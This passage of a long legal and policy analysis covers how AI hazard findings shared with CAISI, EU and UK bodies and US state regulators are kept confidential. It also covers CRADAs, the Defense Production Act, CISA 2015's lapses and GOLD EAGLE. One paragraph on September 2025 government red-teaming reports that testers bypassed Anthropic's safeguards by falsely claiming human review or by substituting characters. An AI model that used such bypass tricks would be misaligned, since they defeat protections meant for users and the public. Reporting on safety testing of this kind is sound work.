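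The main weakness of these agreements is that they are hard to enforce. A suit against the federal government for breach of contract would normally yield only money damages, so it has much the same limits as a takings claim. A memorandum that only recorded intentions would not support a suit for breach.

### Where the results can go

An agreement with CAISI can't stop a congressional committee from asking for a file, and it may not bind other agencies. This matters because the agreements are not only for fixing models. NIST says they are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, which implies that officials outside CAISI will learn at least some of the results. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions close partnerships across the government, including with the intelligence community.

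Other officials may also have reasons to act on the test results. CAISI works with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, according to Investing News Network. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware. After the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models, a developer would have good reason to want a clause limiting the use of CAISI's findings to safety and security work. No public document shows that CAISI has agreed to one.

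CAISI has been unstable. As of May 2026, it had no permanent legal standing because none of the bills to write it into law had passed, according to Tom's Hardware. It therefore had no confidentiality statute of its own. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration reportedly planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

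In November, two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The story, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also carried, described critics' worries that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought the move might bring the center more prominence and money.

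The move also complicates confidentiality. Existing promises came from a body in the Commerce Department and may not bind a White House office that receives the same information. If that office only advises the president, FOIA may not apply to its files, which would protect them from requesters. But CISA 2015's limits on regulatory use might not apply to the office either.

### Cooperative research agreements

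A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, would protect test results more firmly than a memorandum of understanding. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can sign one with a company or a nonprofit. Each side contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a specified research project, although the government can't give its partner money.

The statute bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory's director block disclosure of some of the project's results, including under FOIA, for up to five years after the work produces them. A result qualifies if it would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the partner supplied it.

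The rule for results addresses the problem in the hearing-aid case. Suppose CAISI repeats the invented developer's biological test, item (c), and records its own score. Exemption 4 might not cover that score, because government staff produced it. Under a CRADA, a judge would ask whether the score would have been confidential commercial information if it had come from the developer. CAISI's score would then be about as likely to qualify for protection as the developer's own, for up to five years.

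There are still gaps. The director can choose whether to protect the results, so a developer would want the agreement to commit CAISI to protecting them. The information must also be commercial, which leaves the flaw in other firms' software, item (a), nearly as poorly protected as before. Five years should give the makers enough time to fix that flaw, but may be too short for the safeguard bypass in (b) if the developer publishes the weights, because the bypass will still work on old copies when the protection ends. By then, though, the model may be too outdated for this to matter much.

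In March 2026 CAISI signed one of these agreements with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for computing on information that different organizations hold. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the models, data or test questions confidential. If this works, it could reduce the need for legal protection. A tester that never receives a developer's files has no copy to leak or to release under FOIA, although it would still have the results.

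CAISI's agreements with the big developers are probably not CRADAs. NIST called the OpenMined agreement a CRADA in its headline, but used other terms for the developers' agreements both before and after. This isn't conclusive, because a developer could have both a memorandum and a separate, unannounced research agreement. But a developer can rely on the five-year protection only if its own contract provides it.

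### The September 2025 findings

OpenAI and Anthropic gave one of the few detailed public accounts of this testing in September 2025, in posts on their websites. CAISI and UK AISI had looked for security problems in the companies' systems, and the companies had fixed the problems the testers found. On September 25, NIST confirmed the joint work in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and directed readers to the companies' posts for details.

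OpenAI disclosed the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them. Anthropic's testers found they could get past its safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic later patched these weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

NIST's statement contained no technical findings, so in practice the companies decided how much the public learned. It isn't known whether the agreements gave them that right or CAISI chose to let them publish first. By publishing, the companies gave up any claim to secrecy for the facts they described, but they could still claim it for unpublished details, such as the testers' exact prompts.

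Publishing after the fix works well for closed models but less well for open-weight ones, whose older copies stay vulnerable.

CAISI has since become less open. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press. Developers may welcome the change, but they can't rely on it, because a new director could reverse the current practice or a court could order the records released.

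### Britain and the European Commission

Microsoft announced a testing agreement with UK AISI alongside one with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. UK AISI's access terms don't appear to be public either. Its testing is also voluntary, as Anthropic showed when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

A promise of secrecy has more legal force in Britain than in the United States. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. A confidentiality agreement can therefore help create the exemption, whereas in the United States it only helps prove one part of the corresponding exemption. However, the British exemption covers only what the institute obtained from the developer, not what its own staff discovered, so the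 institute would need other exemptions, such as those for commercial interests and national security, to protect its test results.

Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 only to a limited group of partners working on cyber defense. On June 1 the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to the model, according to PPC Land, citing CNBC. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos. People familiar with the matter said that Washington generally opposed giving it to foreign governments. The Commission had received access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

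The terms of the Mythos agreement were not fully clear when the Commission confirmed it. Regardless of those terms, the Commission's documents also fall under a 2001 EU regulation on public access. The regulation protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. Exemption 4 has no such override, so a hazard finding that a developer treats as a business secret could be easier to obtain from the Commission than from a US agency. The developer would do better to rely on the regulation's separate exception for public security, which has no public-interest override.

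## Confidentiality clauses in AI reporting laws, 2023 to 2026

A law that requires developers to report to the government can also exempt the reports from public records requests, which a testing agreement can't do. The European Union and, briefly, the US government required developers to report fully to officials, who had to keep the information secret. California, New York and Illinois rely more on publication and let developers redact whatever is too sensitive to publish. Both approaches suit hazard findings better than Exemption 4, because the protection doesn't depend on the information being commercial.

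### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's October 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. At first, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could copy itself or help someone make biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. The invented developer gave CAISI much of this information.

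The order relied on the Defense Production Act, whose section 708 can protect agreements between companies. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act. Section 705(d), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, bars officials from publishing or disclosing that information if the president considers it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. The president can lift this restriction only by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully violates it faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

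Section 705(d) would be much easier for a developer to use than Exemption 4, because the developer only has to ask for confidentiality and doesn't need to show that the information is commercial or that disclosure would cause harm. Information about a flaw in another company's software therefore gets the same protection as information about a training method. Section 705(d) probably also counts as an Exemption 3 statute, although a requester could argue that the president's power to lift the secrecy leaves too much discretion.

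The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September. In the Federal Register (2024), it promised to treat everything submitted under the proposed rule as confidential and protected by section 705(d), so companies would not have had to request confidentiality. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. The survey answers should still be protected if companies requested confidentiality, because section 705(d) applies to information the government has already obtained and doesn't depend on the order.

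Section 705(d) covers only information obtained under section 705, so it doesn't protect a finding that a developer volunteers to CAISI. A developer with a dangerous finding might therefore be better protected if the government demanded it. A demand might also protect the government's own test results, because section 705 lets the president inspect a company's property, and a developer could argue that testing its model was an inspection. That argument appears to be untested.

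Section 705(d) also doesn't limit how officials may use the information. It would not have stopped the bureau from using a company's survey answers to impose export controls like those on Anthropic's models in 2026.

Section 705 is less clear about whether officials may pass the information to other agencies. From 1953 to 1992, a separate paragraph in the section on Korean War price-control records expressly barred disclosure "to another Federal agency". The remaining text bars disclosure without specifying a recipient, so an agency could argue that Congress knew how to prohibit sharing within the government and chose not to here.

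### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. An outside expert whom the Commission hires to test a model therefore has the same duty as an official.

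Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires those who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, so as to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property, including source code. Confidentiality must also protect public and national security, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, legal proceedings, and classified information. The security ground suits hazard findings well because it can apply even when disclosure wouldn't harm the developer.

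Article 78 also protects government test results more clearly than Exemption 4 does. It covers information that officials obtain in carrying out their tasks, whether or not a company supplied it. The Commission's own test results should therefore qualify, without the dispute that arose under Exemption 4 in the hearing aid and raisin cases.

The protection for trade secrets has an exception, taken from the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive. Among other things, the directive protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest.

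Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must secure that data and delete it once they no longer need it. Neither Section 705(d) nor any of the three state laws includes a similar duty to delete.

Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information with each other and issue warnings, so a developer that reports to one of them can't assume the others won't see the report. For certain systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, a stricter rule sometimes requires consulting the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it. The Commission and EU countries may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. CAISI and UK AISI test models but don't regulate them, so it is doubtful that this permission covers either body.

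The article sets no penalty for a leak, but a company could seek damages from the EU under its treaties. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of an informant's losses after the Commission's mistakes allowed his employer's lawyers to identify him. Such a suit, like a takings claim in the United States, would come too late to keep a hazard finding from attackers.

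Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't override the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents, because it requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes that regulation. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar overlap in *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a case over a Commission cartel file. It held that neither the competition rules nor the access rules took priority, so the Commission had to apply them consistently with each other. It also let the Commission presume that releasing the file would cause harm, without examining every document.

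Companies have had less success protecting documents they filed to get a product approved. In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the court upheld the agency's decision to release most of PTC's clinical study report. The company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm its commercial interests.

A routine safety report is probably closer to the clinical study, as a requester would argue, than to the cartel file, as the developer would want the Commission to treat it. Like the study, the report describes the tests a company ran on a product it wanted to sell. The developer would have a stronger case if the Commission had opened an investigation, or if the report contained a working attack, which the exception for public security should cover.

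### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They may not redact the report unless a national security law requires it. American developers may need that exception, since Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos.

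Signatories publish only a summary of the model report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make safeguards less effective if published. The Code can't change the law on secrecy, so the full report depends on Article 78 for its protection.

### California's redactions and records exemption

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

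A developer that removes information must describe what kind it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without giving away the secret. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law doesn't require it to send that information to the state.

A developer can consult CAISI before release without triggering the duty to publish. SB 53 doesn't treat a model as deployed when a developer shares it primarily for evaluation, and New York and Illinois have similar exclusions. But hospitals and software makers given early access, as in item (e), would be using the model to defend their systems, so the developer would probably have to publish its report by the time it gives them access.

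In that report, the invented developer would have to summarize the result of its biological test, item (c). It could rely on the public safety ground to redact details that would help an attacker, without having to show that the finding was a trade secret. The same would apply to the safeguard bypass in (b), if the developer's published documents mentioned it at all.

SB 53 separately protects some reports that developers send privately to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's public records law doesn't apply to reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, or reports from employees who raise safety concerns. For the internal-use assessments, the office must also restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know".

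The internal-use assessments come closest to a pre-release consultation, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Most hazard findings wouldn't qualify as critical safety incidents, which generally involve deaths, injuries or other harm that has already happened. If a developer voluntarily sent the office a bypass it found in testing, it might have to rely on another exemption in the public records law.

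Officials can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but they can still send the report. Once a federal agency has a copy, federal FOIA governs that copy. A state exemption isn't an Exemption 3 statute, so the developer would have to argue instead that the report was confidential commercial information.

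### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

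The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five-year retention period, but gives officials more freedom to share what they receive. They may consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sending a report elsewhere, but they don't have to. But the Act expressly keeps a report exempt from New York's public records law after another government body receives it.

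The New York law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use risk assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A requester could raise the error, but a court would probably overlook it because section 1422 says developers submit these assessments confidentially.

Illinois has gone furthest in letting an outsider check what developers redact. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

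Under the Illinois Act, the developer sends the state's emergency management agency and attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, and neither has an express right to the full version. The Act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers from the state's freedom of information law if officials come to hold them. Illinois also seems to have made a drafting mistake, because its exemption for employees' safety reports cites section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

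| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same |
| Duty to justify | Describe the redaction and the reason, as far as secrecy permits | Same | Same |
| Keeping unredacted text | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; for audit reports, the time a model is deployed plus 5 years |
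| Outside reader of unredacted text | None specified | None specified | Annual independent auditor |
| Exempt from state records requests | Incident, internal-use and employee reports | Incident and internal-use reports | Incident, internal-use and employee reports; full audit reports and auditors' papers |
| Staff access to internal-use reports | Specific need to know | Authorized to know | Specific need to know |
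| Before officials pass on incident reports | Must strongly consider secrecy and safety risks | May consider them | Must strongly consider them |

None of the three laws bars the state from using a report against the developer that filed it, or protects the report from discovery in a private lawsuit. CISA 2015 does limit regulatory use, but only of cyber threat indicators.

### The dispute over excessive redaction

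Hattingh criticized the redaction clauses in September 2025, when the state laws were still bills. He argued that the public might need to know a developer's genuine trade secret to understand a model's risks. For example, a competitor might be able to copy a new safety test from its basic premise alone. In that case, the developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and readers couldn't judge whether it was any good.

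He also worried that developers could defend almost any redaction with a weak trade secret claim that nobody could contest. The duty to justify redactions did little to prevent this, because the bills didn't say what counted as a sufficient justification.

The enacted laws allow somewhat more checking than this criticism suggests. They permit only "necessary" redactions, and in New York and Illinois the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time a large developer fails to publish a compliant document. A document with unnecessary redactions arguably doesn't comply. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version and the developer's explanation of the redactions, so routine abuse would probably go unnoticed.

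Illinois's auditor could notice improper redactions, since the audit covers the section of the law that contains the redaction rules. A supporter quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* called the law the first in any state to combine transparency requirements with independent verification. Hattingh doubted that auditors would have the interest or expertise to decide disputed trade secret claims, especially when the developer chooses them. The Act reduces that concern by barring financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

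Hattingh proposed two changes to the law. The first would bar developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. The second would require a developer to send its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after giving the developer a chance to respond and suggest another way to disclose the information. The developer would then publish a revised version.

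Laws outside AI provide precedents for limiting trade secret protection. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge a company's trade secret claim, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. Pennsylvania can require disclosure of health and safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

Hattingh's standard would still let developers redact a bypass or an unpatched flaw to protect public safety or cybersecurity. This creates a loophole, because a developer that could no longer withhold an embarrassing result as a trade secret could withhold it as a security risk instead. The attorney general would need to be able to review every ground for redaction, with help from people who can judge whether a detail is dangerous.

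None of the three enacted laws includes either change. Hattingh found that the New York and Illinois bills he examined let the attorney general request the unredacted safety protocol, but the final texts dropped that check.

Developers can reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Under the current laws, the full text usually stays with the company, which has a strong incentive to guard it. A state office holding unredacted files from every large developer would be an obvious target for theft. Companies have already won some protection in Illinois, where lawmakers amended SB 315 after several parties, including Anthropic, raised concerns. The changes covered how to protect proprietary information, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station My Rewind 93.5.

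A developer could also argue that strict limits on redaction would make the documents less informative. Companies write their own safety frameworks and have considerable freedom over how much detail to include. Hattingh treats this freedom as a reason his proposal wouldn't burden them much, but it also makes the limits easy to avoid. A company that expects to lose a dispute over a redaction can leave the sensitive detail out of the document.

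The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to confidential review than to publication. The EU already expects signatories to its Code to give the AI Office unredacted reports, and Illinois lets auditors read the full text under restrictions the developer sets. An attorney general's staff could likewise review disputed passages at the company's offices without keeping copies.

States may find it harder to tighten these clauses later. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredients to reduce health risks. Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh fears that AI developers will form the same expectation if states accept every redaction now. New York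 has some defense against that argument because its law already allows regulators to consider additional publication requirements.

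## The lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity law, 2025 and 2026

CISA 2015 protects a report of an unpatched software flaw well, but only while the Act is in force. Congress has let it expire twice and, since the first lapse, has renewed it only for months at a time. The lapses are a rough test of whether companies share information because the law protects them. Sharing seems to have held up fairly well, although the evidence is limited and neither lapse lasted long.

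### From one deadline to the next

The Act was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Congress was widely expected to renew it until a few months before that date, but the effort stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that the Act lapsed on the same night as federal agencies' funding. The bill that ended the resulting government shutdown revived the Act, and its expiry date has since moved with the government's funding deadlines.

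| Dates | Status of CISA 2015 |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force under the original Act |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

President Trump signed the latest stopgap on September 2, 2026, according to Keller's *Trump and the outgoing Congress face a Dec. 11 deadline*. This time the renewal came four weeks early.

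### What a lapse changes

Information that a company shared before the Act expired keeps its protection, as Mayer Brown explains. If the invented developer had reported the flaw in item (a) to Homeland Security on September 30, 2025, the report would have stayed exempt from FOIA throughout the lapse. The Act would not have protected the same report sent a day later.

Inside Privacy (2025) notes that companies could still share threat information after the Act expired, but without its FOIA exemption, limits on liability or protection of legal privilege. A lapse also suspends the Act's override of privacy statutes, so a developer whose finding came from customers' messages would have to check those statutes before sharing it.

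Some other protections remain. The 2002 Act on critical infrastructure has no expiry date, so a developer can still mark a report under that Act and send it to Homeland Security. Exemption 4 still applies, though it may do little to protect a report about a flaw in someone else's software. The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity sharing also remains in effect. A developer that reports to CAISI loses more, because the 2002 Act doesn't cover CAISI. During a lapse, only a contract might keep regulators from using such a report against the developer.

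Congress can repair some of this by making a renewal retroactive. During the 2025 shutdown, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan introduced a bill to extend liability protection back over the gap, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Under that bill, a company sued over something it shared in October could have asked a court to dismiss the case. If Congress also restored the FOIA exemption retroactively, an agency could use it to refuse a request that was still pending. But a retroactive renewal doesn't help if an agency has already released a document or a company was too nervous to send a warning. A company deciding whether to share during a gap also can't know whether Congress will make a renewal retroactive, so it would be unwise to count on that protection.

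### Whether companies stopped sharing

During the first lapse, The Cipher Brief reported experts' warnings that sharing between companies and the federal government could fall by as much as 80 percent. About a month in, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady". He credited the agency's reputation and its long-term tools for working with companies, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Homeland Security had said it would keep its sharing platform running without the law.

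An opinion piece in CyberScoop claimed the opposite, that indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70 percent. It attributed the figure to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners. Both accounts could be true if companies had moved to phone calls and private email, which formal channels don't record. Neither is strong evidence, because Andersen had an obvious reason to reassure people, and the opinion piece treated the lapse as a national danger and gave no source that a reader could check.

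Michael Daniel is probably the most useful source. He is a former White House cyber coordinator who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. A count of indicators from existing participants would not show that effect.

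On this evidence, the lapses had limited practical effect, but they were a poor test of how much the law's protections matter. The first lasted six weeks and the second a few days. Companies that expected Congress to restore the law had little reason to dismantle systems they would soon need again. They also had little time to learn what harm sharing without protection might cause them, because a lawsuit or FOIA dispute can take months to appear and years to finish.

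The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, so absent officials could have caused a fall in sharing as easily as worried lawyers. Federal capacity also changed over the following year. Daniel said CISA was sending out fewer alerts, which he blamed on lower staffing and funding.

The lapses tested companies that were already sharing information, much of it routine. A developer deciding whether to tell the government that its unreleased model can break into hospital software faces a rarer and more serious choice. Its lawyers would probably review that report individually, and might well block it during a lapse even if the company's automated threat feeds kept running.

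Earlier evidence suggests that legal protection alone is also not enough to produce sharing. In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, even though the Act was in force throughout. The inspector general attributed the drop largely to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing over security concerns, and also criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

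A government agency caused most of the fall, so that record provides little evidence about companies' fear of liability. It does show that the volume figures can be misleading: if one contributor can account for most of the traffic, a large change in the total may provide almost no information about how many companies are willing to share, or whether what they send is useful.

### GOLD EAGLE

The Act became more important to AI developers on July 14, 2026, when the White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. Executive Order 14409 had required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse. The Treasury manages it with contributions from CISA, the Defense Department and private companies, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse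 mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering them.

The clearinghouse takes in reports of software flaws, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then sends selected findings to VINCE, an older platform where the people who report flaws can work with the software's makers on disclosure and repair, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates VINCE. The government also plans to look for flaws itself with closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

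GOLD EAGLE suits item (a) well, because the developer's model found the flaw and other companies have to fix it. It suits a safeguard bypass like (b) less well, because the bypass is a weakness in the AI model itself, and GOLD EAGLE was built to repair software that AI has scanned. It has no obvious role for the biological test result in (c) or the release plans in (d).

In a July 2026 letter to House leaders, several industry associations wrote that the clearinghouse was "fundamentally at risk" unless Congress extended CISA 2015, according to Federal News Network. The associations wanted the extension anyway, but a senior White House official had made much the same claim at the clearinghouse's launch, telling reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

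The clearinghouse could probably keep operating during a lapse, because an executive order created it and the White House said it used the government's existing authorities and resources. The Treasury could still accept reports, but new ones would lack the Act's protections, and some companies might withhold theirs. It is not yet known whether they would, because the Act has been in force since GOLD EAGLE opened.

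Even when the Act is in force, it may not protect every report to GOLD EAGLE. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending information through a university-run platform counts as sharing it with the federal government, or that they can skip the Act's designated federal process.

The answer affects which protections a developer gets. If a court treated the university's institute as a private organization, the developer could have liability protection without using a special channel, but the FOIA exemption might cover only what the institute passed on to an agency. If the court treated the institute as part of the government, the exemption would apply from the start, but liability protection would depend on the channel the developer used, as it does for reports to CAISI.

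The institute is a federally funded research and development center, which must be independent and generally may not compete with private industry. Companies therefore have less reason to fear that it will exploit their secrets commercially. But K&L Gates notes that such a center must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The institute's sponsor is the Defense Department, so a developer worried about the military's interest in unpatched flaws would want to know how much the institute passes on to the department.

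Finding the flaw carries a separate legal risk. If a developer's model probes someone else's system without permission, reporting the result doesn't excuse the probing. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime statute for good-faith security research. That policy gives researchers no rights in court and doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and any administration can change it.

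When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), which also said Anthropic was expected to take part. The Record reported that administrators were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said companies might hesitate to report flaws, especially those with no fix yet, because they knew so little about how they would be protected. He wanted Congress to add explicit protection for companies that come forward (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

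The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests contract terms for GOLD EAGLE participants as a fallback if the Act lapses or doesn't apply. Those terms would have the same limits as CAISI's testing agreements.

### The fight over renewal

The main obstacle to a long-term renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to attach a free speech amendment and said he would support a long-term renewal that included it. He told Roll Call the amendment would make it illegal for the government to try to restrict speech by sending the FBI to threaten companies such as Twitter and Facebook.

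Paul's concern comes from the Biden years, when CISA tried to influence how social media companies moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing that agency with the law that shares its initials. The criticism has some merit, because renewing the Act wouldn't authorize officials to pressure anyone over a post.

But Paul's demand doesn't depend on the Act having caused the problem. The agency he distrusts has a central role in the sharing program, and a renewal that both parties want is one of the few bills he can use to get a vote on limits he considers overdue. As a result, companies' legal protection depends on a dispute about something else. Peters says Paul has blocked every long-term extension, while Paul says he has raised the amendment with Peters several times without success.

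Paul's opponents have wide support. The White House has favored a ten-year renewal, and in 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to extend the Act through 2035 with some changes. Peters sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date. One would make no other changes to the Act, and the other is his retroactive bill.

Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to update it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like new ones for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

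The annual defense bill has been the most likely route around Paul's committee. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026 (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). Section 1706 would extend CISA 2015 through 2035. It would also define AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The government would have to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time and to offer technical help to organizations that use them. Defining AI would not by itself make a safeguard bypass a cyber threat indicator, so section 1706 could renew the Act without answering one of AI developers' main questions.

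On November 1, 35 business associations urged the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees to keep section 1706 in the final bill. The Senate hadn't begun debating its own version because a July vote to start debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats had objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost, not to information sharing. The defense bill was still unfinished in early December, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

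That left another stopgap as the quickest way to avoid a third lapse. The White House asked Congress for one lasting through March 31, 2027. By about December 4, negotiators were discussing a spending measure that would run into late March, but Democrats wanted it to restrict money for offensive operations against Iran, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Even if the negotiators agreed, the measure would extend CISA 2015 only if Congress again included the Act in it.

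Paul's influence over the issue should weaken in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a Democrat will take over his committee. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsored his bill to renew the Act unchanged for ten years.

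## The unpublished federal framework of 2026 and the lawsuit over it

Around August 1, 2026, officials finished the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release. They went over it with selected companies but declined to publish it, and Protect Democracy sued under FOIA to get it. The government relied on CISA 2015 to withhold the framework while Congress argued over renewing the Act. The lawsuit tests whether laws that protect companies' secrets also protect the government's rules for handling those secrets.

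### What the order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

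In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to:

- ask whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
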